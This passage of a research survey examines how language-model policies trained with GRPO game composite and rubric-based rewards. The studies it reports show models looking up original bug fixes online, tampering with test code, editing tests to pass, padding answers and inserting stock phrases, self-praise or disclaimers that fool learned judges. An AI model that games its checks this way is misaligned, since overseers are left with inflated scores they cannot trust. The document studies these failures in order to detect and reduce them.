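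Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1, this time with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Under GRPO, reducing the length weight to 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME responses by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. At 0.25, the share clearly rose. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximizes a much easier term whatever the weights, though the result at 0.25 shows that a large enough difference in weight does have an effect.

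The cancellation of weights in unanimous groups can explain only part of this. Liu and colleagues found similar results with their own method, which keeps the weights from canceling by normalizing each term separately, as Girgis and colleagues do. A simpler explanation is that the run was longer than the length term needed. If the term can reach its maximum in a fifth of the run, it can probably still reach it before the run ends with half the optimization pressure.

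A graded length term can do more damage. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also rewarded both correct answers and brevity, without a learned judge. Its length term declined gradually for longer responses and reached zero at 2,048 tokens. GRPO training shortened the average response on four math benchmarks from 2,212 tokens to 834, and average accuracy fell from 47.8% to 33.2%. Nearly all the loss was on the two sets of competition problems. Accuracy on AIME fell from 50.0% to 8.3%, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, barely changed.

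These experiments show that optimization can shift toward one term of a composite reward at another's expense, even when a program computes every term and no judge is involved.

### Program checks that a policy can game

A length limit is hard to cheat because the program measures exactly what the designer wants, whereas many other program checks measure only a proxy for it.

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied small models answering multiple-choice medical questions. The prompt instructed the models to put step-by-step reasoning inside one pair of tags and the chosen letter inside another. The models earned the basic reward for a correct letter in the right place. Some responses put only the answer inside the reasoning tags, such as a single sentence naming the correct eye drops. Others put their reasoning before the tags.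 An earlier study, Med-RLVR, had reported both behaviors.

It is less clear that training caused these violations. On 200 test questions, the violation rate was 3% for the original Llama model and 11% for the version trained without penalties. The same training lowered a Qwen model's rate from 60% to 23%. Tarek and Beheshti then added two penalties, one for a long preamble and one for reasoning text that resembled phrases like "the correct answer is". The rates dropped to 6% and 5%, but on questions from a different dataset the Llama model's rate rose from 32% to 36%. The penalties also used the same tests as the violation counts. The second penalty relied on a trained text-similarity model, so the fix for a programmed check was partly learned.

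The evidence from coding is stronger. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a model to fix real software bugs, with a reward that depended on whether the repaired program passed a test suite. The team had already closed some loopholes, for instance by deleting later changes from each project's history, since these could reveal the fix. The model still found shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. The team counted a pass as "hacked" if an automated monitor detected such a shortcut and "clean" otherwise.

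| Training | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Tests plus a penalty from the monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

These are averages over three benchmarks. The model trained on tests alone passed more often, but two-fifths of its passes were hacked, so anyone comparing the two models by pass rate would have chosen the worse one. Late in the training run without the monitor, the rate of clean passes fell sharply while the pass rate stayed high. The 0.6% may be too low because the monitor that counted the shortcuts had also penalized them in training. The policy could have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses, although the team kept adding new patterns to the monitor.

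Some ways of cheating worked better than others. In a separate review of a model's attempts on its training tasks, 60% of all attempts passed, compared with 72% of those that retrieved an existing solution and 41% of those that tampered with the testing code. The model may have tampered more on harder tasks, so the 41% pass rate doesn't prove that tampering is useless.

Because tests were the only reward, this experiment couldn't show optimization shifting between terms. It does show that a term scored by tests rather than a judge can be easy to inflate, which would also make it an easy target in a composite reward.

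A designer can look for this weakness before training. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or redefining basic operators, so its pass rate on these tasks is its cheating rate.

### When a term stops paying

Judged terms might still be special. Once the policy satisfies a sound check with a maximum score, it can gain no more reward from that check, but it might keep gaining reward from a judge's errors for as long as training lasts.

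The first half of this claim follows because constant terms drop out of the GRPO advantage. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) also proves this for an auxiliary term added to a correctness check. The training curves fit too. In one set of runs by Wang and colleagues with separately normalized terms, correctness improved substantially only when the length term was close to its maximum.

However, a term with a high average score can still vary within groups. Suppose each response independently has a 98% chance of meeting a length limit. With 16 responses per problem, 28% of groups will contain at least one that is too long. If exactly one is too long and the other terms are constant, that response gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. Wang and colleagues regard this influence as a problem because it takes optimization effort away from harder terms. But it also stops the policy from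 drifting back over the limit.

A bounded check doesn't always reach its maximum first, either. In Ichihara and colleagues' instruction-following run, the bounded length term fell because the reward model rewarded longer answers.

The Qwen Team's work on web pages supports the second half of the claim. Its reward came from language-model judges. Judges given only the source code and still screenshots scored longer code higher, so the policy learned to write more and more of it. This kind of error has no natural stopping point, unlike a length limit. When the team instead used a judge given recordings of a program clicking through the finished page, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. Both kinds of judge were learned, so the exploit depended on what evidence the judge received.

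Judged terms can also reach a maximum. For example, a stock phrase can make a yes-or-no clarity judge accept every output. A judge's errors can keep raising the reward only when its scores are open-ended or finely graded, or when its rubric has many criteria whose scores can still be inflated. Unsound program checks can also keep raising the reward, as in the Qwen Team's coding run, where shortcuts continued to displace clean solutions late in training.

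Whether a term is learned therefore matters only indirectly. The direct factors are its spread, how easily the policy can raise it, whether it has a maximum, and whether it is sound. Judged terms tend to be less sound because designers use them for qualities that no program can check. Their flaws are also harder to find by inspection. Anyone who reads the readability formula can see that text without Japanese words will avoid most of its deductions, but a neural judge has no comparable formula to read.

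The two views may also describe different stages of the same run. Early on, training improves whichever term is easiest, often a format or length check. As those checks reach their maximum and stop varying, the judge's score determines more of each update, as the first view predicts. Answers are short once a sound length check reaches its maximum, but if a stock phrase wrongly raises a clarity judge's score, the phrase ends up in every answer. Every answer then gets the same mark, so the judge gives GRPO no signal to remove the phrase.

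## The view that the damage falls on qualities no term measures

Both views so far attribute the damage to a term that is too easy to raise. A third holds that training harms qualities that no term measures while improving the ones that are measured. This can happen even if every program check is sound and every verdict from the judge is correct, so a designer who searches for the weakest judged term may find nothing wrong.

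For example, a coding assistant's reward might cover tests and clarity but not security, yet security can still change during training. GRPO's advantage is the total reward rescaled, so within a group an unmeasured quality has the same correlation with the advantage as with the reward. Training makes the code less secure if the higher-scoring outputs tend to be less secure, but improves security if they tend to be more secure, even though no term rewards it. There is therefore reason to hold this view only if there is reason to expect a negative correlation.

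### A model of limited effort

Wang and Huang find that reason in limited effort. In their model an output has N qualities, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort, B, among all N. More effort on quality i always improves it, with diminishing returns. The designer gives quality i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each quality it covers a reward weight rᵢ. The policy then behaves as if it were maximizing total quality under these effective weights:

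effective weight = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers quality i

effective weight = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how much the evaluation drives the policy's behavior. The remainder, 1 − λ, describes how much the designer's real aims drive it, to the extent that the policy has absorbed them.

Each uncovered quality keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, while each covered quality keeps more because rᵢ is positive. Since the budget is fixed, effort moves from uncovered qualities to covered ones. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered qualities get less effort than under the designer's ideal split.

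Suppose a medical assistant's answers have two qualities, completeness and accuracy, and the evaluation covers only completeness. Each quality has a true weight of 1, and completeness has a reward weight of 1. In total, 100 units of effort are available, and each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it. The best ratio of efforts is the square of the ratio of effective weights.

| λ | Effective weight of accuracy | Effort on completeness | Effort on accuracy | Total quality |
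|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideal) | 1.0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The last row matches an older, more extreme result from *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a system that optimizes an incomplete objective with limited resources. They proved that if the optimization settles at a fixed point, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. By contrast, Wang and Huang's policy still puts some effort into uncovered qualities as long as λ is below 1.

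Wang and Huang suggest dividing each quality's effective weight by its true weight before deployment to predict where effort will go. They also say that a covered quality gets less than its ideal effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. The example contradicts this, since completeness gets 78 units instead of the ideal 50 when its reward weight is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, because accuracy has lost even more weight. The ratios are useful for comparing qualities, but a ratio below 1 doesn't by itself mean that a quality will get too little effort.

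### What the assumptions carry

The model compares the policy's split of effort with the ideal split of the same budget. It doesn't compare the trained policy with the untrained one. Suppose training raises λ from 0 to 0.5 but also makes the policy more capable, which triples the budget to 300. Accuracy then gets 60 units of effort, which is far below its ideal share of 150 but more than the 50 it got before training. The model predicts an actual decline in accuracy only if the budget stays fixed or grows slightly.

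The meaning of effort is also unclear for some qualities. Checking facts takes work, but a short answer takes less work than a long one. A policy that pads its answers adds material that earns reward, and that material makes the answer less concise, so the loss doesn't come from a shortage of effort. The model leaves out this kind of direct conflict because each quality in it depends only on the effort spent on that quality. Wang and Huang instead explain verbosity as a case where the evaluation overvalues length.

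Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing the policy's behavior with and without evaluation. They don't treat it as a fixed property of a model. Without this separate measurement, one can explain almost any amount of neglect by choosing a suitable λ after the fact. They leave experimental tests to future work.

Like Holmstrom and Milgrom, they acknowledge that effort on one quality can help another. A quality that no term measures can then correlate positively with the reward, which makes the predicted neglect less severe.

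### The same answers judged with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested what happens to qualities outside a rubric. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using model-written rubrics from the RubricHub collection. A judge decided every criterion, so the reward had no hard-checked terms.

They used two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, which gave four main runs across the two subjects. Their reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority vote on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

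The medical run with the stronger judge is the best test because judge error is less likely to explain the result. The panel compared the trained and original models' answers to 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Majority votes produced a winner under both methods on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

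The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges weren't neutral, however, because they had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares two standards, and the trained model is worse only if users prefer the judges' standard, as most people asking a medical question probably do.

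A stronger training judge also prevented much of the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points with the weaker judge and about 1 point with the stronger one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points. But even in science with the stronger judge, where the rating fell least, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much these figures would vary between runs.

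### Criteria that ask for something and criteria that forbid it

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss came from what the rubrics required. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. *Presence-based* criteria require something to appear, such as three symptoms, a particular fact or advice to see a doctor. *Absence-based* criteria forbid something or require the judge to verify that the answer is free of errors. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

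| Criteria | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Safety advice and disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Verifying correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Forbidding something | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The rise in presence-based criteria added 0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4 percentage points to the rubric score, and the fall in absence-based criteria subtracted 0.086 × 2.0 = 0.2 points. The policy could therefore do slightly worse on what the rubrics prohibited and lose almost nothing in score. Safety advice rose more than any other category, and a policy can often satisfy those criteria by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

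Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Across checkpoints, the policy's answers to a prompt tended to be longer when they met more presence-based criteria, with a correlation of 0.53. They also tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect was no higher. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, so some of the 0.85-point drop may reflect longer answers rather than less accurate claims, though readers of the longer answers would still encounter more errors.

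The losses were smaller when the same trained model answered prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Conciseness fell by 1.38 points, factual correctness by 0.42 and the overall rating by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight. But they didn't train the policy on those rubrics, and the judges didn't use them for these ratings. A more likely explanation is that the answers to these prompts grew by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 in the main experiment.

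### Adding the missing qualities to the reward

If omissions cause the damage, adding the missing qualities to the reward should reduce it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same starting model and RubricHub's medical questions but a different training judge. GPT-5.4, which saw no rubric, then compared each trained model with the original.

| Training reward | Win rate against original | Average length in characters |
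|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus one criterion for necessity and one for correctness | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric with more weight on absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Rubric plus a check of each sentence for necessity and correctness | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The original model's answers averaged 2,432 characters. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model trained on the rubric alone answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then started a new answer, repeating this several times.

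In the most successful version, the reward combined the rubric score with the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct. The policy kept most of its improvement on the rubric, meeting 32.5% of the criteria by weight, compared with 35.7% when trained on the rubric alone and 22.6% before training. Because Ryu and colleagues changed the reward and retrained the model, their result is stronger evidence that omitted qualities cause much of the loss than the earlier correlations were.

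But adding two criteria for the same qualities barely helped, possibly because an answer passed the necessity criterion only if every part of it was needed. If all the long answers in a group fail it, the criterion drops out of the GRPO advantage. A score for each sentence can still distinguish an answer with a little padding from one with a lot.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but disputes that incomplete rubrics are the main cause. After medical training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's rubric score on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether answers were appropriate for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Combining the training criteria differently, without rewording them, recovered about a third of that loss. Adding one criterion requiring the answer to stay on topic and suit the user recovered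 nearly as much, raising appropriateness to 34.2 without lowering the rubric score. Neither change restored the original level, so the missing criterion accounts for only part of the damage.

Length doesn't explain the rest, since a version of the training that produced 42% shorter answers left appropriateness at 27.1. The loss also depends on the subject. On a different measure of appropriateness covering several subjects, rubric training lowered scores in medicine, science and dialogue but raised them by 16 points in writing.

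Designers can look for qualities a reward omits before training by damaging good answers and checking whether the reward falls. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes such a test on 300 medical cases, with rewards scaled to 100. Recommending an unjustified high-risk test changed the reward by +0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice changed it by −0.9. Both changes were smaller than the +1.1 from a harmless paraphrase, so the reward was barely sensitive to either kind of damage. Naming an extra relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.

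### How an omission differs from false credit

A stronger judge can find false credit by applying the same rubric. But if the rubric omits a quality, the omission doesn't make any verdict wrong, so finding it requires an evaluation that goes beyond the rubric.

An answer can improve and still receive too high a score. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria. The original model's answer meets two of them. The trained model's answer meets three, but the training judge marks all four as met.

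| Score | Original answer | Trained answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reference score, same rubric | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Overall rating without the rubric, 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |

Half of the rise in the training score is false credit, and the other half reflects a real improvement because the new answer contains something useful that the old one lacked. The overall rating still falls because the new answer is three times as long and contains irrelevant claims that no criterion covers. A perfect judge would remove the false credit but wouldn't penalize the padding. Comparing the training score with the reference score wouldn't reveal the padding, because both use the same rubric.

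Mahmoud and colleagues found both problems in their medical run with the stronger judge. Between 15% and 21% of newly credited criteria were credited wrongly. The training and reference scores still rose closely together, while ratings made without the rubric fell.

Adding a term for a neglected quality can also create a new weakness. The new term may become the easiest judged term to inflate, because it is usually scored by a judge and neglected qualities are often hard to judge. When Ryu and colleagues compared their training judge with three stronger models, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 on ordinary rubric criteria but only 0.53 on whether a sentence was necessary.

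## Evidence from rubrics graded entirely by a judge

When a judged score rises during training, either the outputs have improved or the policy has learned to produce outputs the judge overrates. If effort shifts to the weakest judged term, much of the rise should come from overrating, and the errors should be concentrated where the judge is weakest. Two studies test this with rewards that a judge decides entirely. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the mistakes of ordinary judges over four training runs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known weakness in a judge and measured how long a policy took to find it.

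### How much of the new credit is false

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues scored the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each subject. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of false credit, by weight, among the criteria newly marked as met since the last checkpoint:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

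Suppose the training judge has newly credited four criteria.

| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Reference judges rejecting it | False credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | 3 | 0 of 3 | No |
| Lists three warning signs | 2 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 2 | 2 of 3 | No |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 0 of 3 | No |

The new credit has a total weight of 8, of which 2 is false, so the false credit rate is 25%. If two rejections were enough to count credit as false, the rate would be 50%.

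The results depended heavily on the training judge.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher reference scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

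Some of this is ordinary judge error rather than exploitation. Before any training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, according to the reference panel's majority vote. Some of these errors enter the count at every checkpoint.

The rate can rise without any increase in false credit, because it is false credit divided by all new credit. If the judge gives 10 units of false credit at every checkpoint, and legitimate new credit falls from 15 units to 5 as the policy runs out of easy improvements, the rate rises from 40% to 67%.

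The total scores are better evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. In the science run, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then fell to 0.35. The training score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in both runs. If the judge had made mistakes at the same rate whatever the answers looked like, its score would have leveled off along with the reference score. The policy must have moved toward answers that this judge overrates.

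So the gains were largely real early in training but not later. Scores on HealthBench, which a different model graded, followed the same pattern. Training with the weak judge raised them from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but they fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, they reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. *Rubric Dropout* found a similar divergence with the same weak judge but a different policy and reference judge, and reports that the training judge wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of criteria, so nearly all its errors favored the policy.

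The 15–28% false credit under the strong judge is harder to interpret, because some of it may be disagreement between equally good graders. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to accuracy on met and unmet criteria. Members of the reference panel scored 79.4 to 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched the experts about as well as the judges that were used to correct it.

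The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, only 4 to 6 points lower than the strong one. It would have been hard to predict from this gap, measured on a fixed set of answers, how much the training runs would differ.

### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining the training judge's mistake. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error. The examples below are invented.

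| Kind of error | Example criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly accepts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound: the answer meets only part of the criterion | Recommends rest and fluids | Recommends rest | 36.0% |
| Implicit as explicit: the answer never states what the criterion requires | States that antibiotics don't work on viruses | Calls the illness viral and suggests waiting | 34.6% |
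| Imprecise verification: the answer is related but not specific enough | Names iron-deficiency anemia | Discusses anemia in general | 29.4% |

The judge's most common mistake within these groups was giving credit when only one of two required elements was present, which accounted for 32.9% of all cases. The second most common, at 21.1%, was accepting an answer because it was on the right general topic. The grading prompt included an explicit instruction to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing, so about a third of the false credits violated that instruction.

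Stronger models make this mistake too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion that required similar software tests to be merged into parameterized ones. GPT-5.4 accepted the work because some tests were parameterized, even though others still repeated each other. GPT-5.4 is also one of the three reference judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used, so one such mistake can keep a real false credit out of their count.

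Judges can also be too strict. In another case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described a suitable safeguard because the answer didn't explicitly call it necessary. If the reference panel reads criteria this literally, some of the training judge's implicit-as-explicit "errors" were reasonable verdicts.

### Whether the errors concentrate

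The proportions of the three kinds of error hardly changed during training. They were also nearly the same in both subjects and for both judges, although the weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produces more of the same kinds of error.

This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that optimization pressure concentrates. If partial compounds had been the easiest errors to trigger and training had concentrated on them, their share should have grown.

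However, writing long answers that touch on many topics can trigger all three kinds of false credit at once. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. In science, they grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times. Such answers will partly meet more criteria, hint at more claims and come close to more of the required concepts. If the policy learned only to write this way, false credits of every kind could increase while their proportions stayed the same.

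The classification method would also hide some forms of concentration. GPT-5.4 was instructed to give the structural reason for each error without mentioning the answer's content. Suppose the policy had learned one stock sentence that persuaded the judge on hundreds of different criteria. GPT-5.4 would have described some of those cases as missing a required element and others as a loose topic match, and the results would not have shown the sentence.

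The rubrics limit how far the proportions can move, because a judge can make a partial-compound error only on a criterion with more than one part. A better test of concentration would group the false credits by the policy's wording and check whether a few wordings account for a growing share.

So the stable mix counts against concentration on one kind of mistake, but it leaves open whether training concentrated on one kind of answer.

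### A weakness planted in advance

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows beforehand which flaws it has, and several may operate together. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding a flaw of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, has two judges. One grades the answer against its rubric, which gives the *clean score*. The other checks only whether the answer has one particular feature, such as a favored word, and returns 1 or 0. The reward is

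training score = clean score + α × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

where α is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. This is a composite reward with two judged terms, and the second is a learned predicate that has nothing to do with quality. If the clean score stops rising while the training score continues to climb, the bonus must be responsible.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with GRPO. Both judges ran on the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The prompts came from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. The researchers tested four biases on each set, one per run:

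- a lexical bias toward certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench;
- a tone bias toward blessings and warm, reassuring closings;
- a self-praise bias toward answers that commend themselves, for instance by declaring that they meet every requirement;
- a format bias toward a particular three-part structure.

To date the start of hacking, they looked for the first step at which two measures had both crossed their thresholds: the average gap between the training score and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset. The gap equals α times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so with α at 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn it.

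| Prompts | Bias | Onset step | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | | |
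| HealthBench | Format | No hacking | | |

The bonus was worth up to 0.5 in all eight runs, but the policy took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit it in six of them and never exploited it in the other two. The size of a judge's error therefore can't determine how soon the policy exploits it.

### Why some biases surface earlier

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often each feature appears in good answers. They took the first 60 steps, before hacking had begun in any run, and called an answer good if its clean score was above 0.5. The odds ratio in the table is

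odds ratio = (odds that a good answer has the feature) / (odds that a poor answer has it)

A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and poor answers. The ratio for self-praise on VerInstruct is 0.53, so self-praise is about half as common in good answers as in poor ones.

Within each set of prompts, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a feature of good answers gets reinforced along with whatever makes those answers good, while a feature of poor answers has to overcome their low clean scores. For example, if self-praising answers score 0.2 lower on average, the 0.5 bonus gives them a net advantage of only 0.3. The formula from Ichihara and colleagues predicts the same pattern, since a term's correlation with the GRPO advantage falls when the term is negatively correlated with the other terms.

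The evidence for this is thin. Each set of prompts has only three successful runs, and two perfect orderings in the predicted direction would occur by chance one time in 36. Across the two sets combined, the order isn't perfect, because the lexical bias on VerInstruct had the highest odds ratio but only the third-earliest onset.

The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. A feature found in one answer out of 10,000 can have a high ratio and still be too rare for GRPO to reinforce. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains the two runs without hacking, since a model seldom ends its response to an instruction-following task with a blessing or forces a complex medical answer into a rigid format. They expect longer training would have uncovered both biases, but didn't test this.

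The biases that took longest to surface lowered test scores the most. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and a model trained without any bonus scored 33.3. Models trained with the lexical and format bonuses scored 27.3, and the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The lexical and tone runs scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model, but the self-praise run scored 36.1, well below it.

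Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the clean score isn't a reference score, because it comes from an ordinary language model and is part of the reward. The policy could have exploited that model's flaws as well, and CHERRL would miss hacking of that kind.

### How fast a bias spreads

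Once hacking started, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every hacked run except the one with the format bias.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the format was hard for the model to produce. They tested this by asking the untrained Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the favored words every time, the tone 98.7% of the time, and self-praise 95%, but the format only 66%. The slow spread of the format bias fits this explanation, although it comes from a single run.

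They also varied the size of the bonus for two of the biases.

| Bias | Bonus α | Odds ratio | Onset step | Step at which 20% of answers had the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench lexical | 0.3 | 0.79 | 133 | 139 |
| HealthBench lexical | 0.5 | 0.91 | 91 | 93 |
| HealthBench lexical | 1.0 | 0.87 | 70 | 80 |
| VerInstruct format | 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 171 |
| VerInstruct format | 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 171 |
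| VerInstruct format | 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 169 |

A larger bonus made the favored words spread sooner, but it didn't change how soon the format reached 20% of answers. At every bonus size, the format then took about 140 more steps to reach 30%. A larger bonus doesn't seem to help much when the policy struggles to produce a pattern. Standardization within the group may be part of the reason, because the size of the bonus cancels out of the advantage whenever all the clean scores in a group are equal.

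The format's onset came earlier with a larger bonus, but this may only reflect how onset is defined. With α at 1.0, a gap of 0.10 requires only 10% of answers to earn the bonus, compared with 33% when α is 0.3. If the thresholds stayed the same, the gap would reach them sooner with a larger bonus even if the format spread no faster.

Wang and colleagues say that lower odds ratios went with later onsets at every bonus size, but their figures show the opposite for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, where the format had the higher odds ratio of the two biases and a much later onset. A plausible reason is that the format is harder to produce. If so, the difficulty of a pattern affects how soon hacking starts as well as how fast it spreads. The two biases also come from different sets of prompts, so they aren't strictly comparable.

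### Common, rewarded and easy to repeat

CHERRL's bonus rewarded its feature every time. Real judges accept some bad answers often and others rarely, so flaws can differ both in how often the policy produces them and in how often the judge accepts them. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of answers with flaw A, which appears in 0.1% of the policy's outputs, and 10% of answers with flaw B, which appears in 5%. Out of 10,000 outputs, the judge wrongly rewards 4 with flaw A and 50 with flaw B. GRPO therefore has far more rewarded examples of flaw B to reinforce, even though the judge accepts flaw A at four times the rate.

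Lyu and colleagues calculated the product of both factors before training. They planted 14 patterns, and in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of the 12 runs. In 5 of the 12, the pattern exploited first ranked highest on neither factor alone.

They then did six runs in which they planted only two patterns, chosen so that frequency and acceptance rate predicted different winners. The product of the two measures predicted the winner in all six. In one pair, the policy was much more likely to answer with a lone opening brace than with the words "Thought process:". The brace won first, even though the judge accepted it on 69% of problems and the words on 86%.

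By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced the brace in both runs. When most answers in a group are braces, the group's average reward approaches the brace's own acceptance rate, so a brace earns little advantage, while an answer that the judge accepts more often still earns one. A larger error can therefore win eventually, as long as the policy still produces it occasionally. In a run with another pair of patterns, the one that the judge accepted more often had already disappeared from the policy's answers, and the first winner stayed in place.

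The rate of errors also matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can trigger may stall training or ruin the model. In one of those studies, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped.

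In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a program that checked arithmetic answers. Random errors delayed training but had little effect on the final result. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker and 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", but fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

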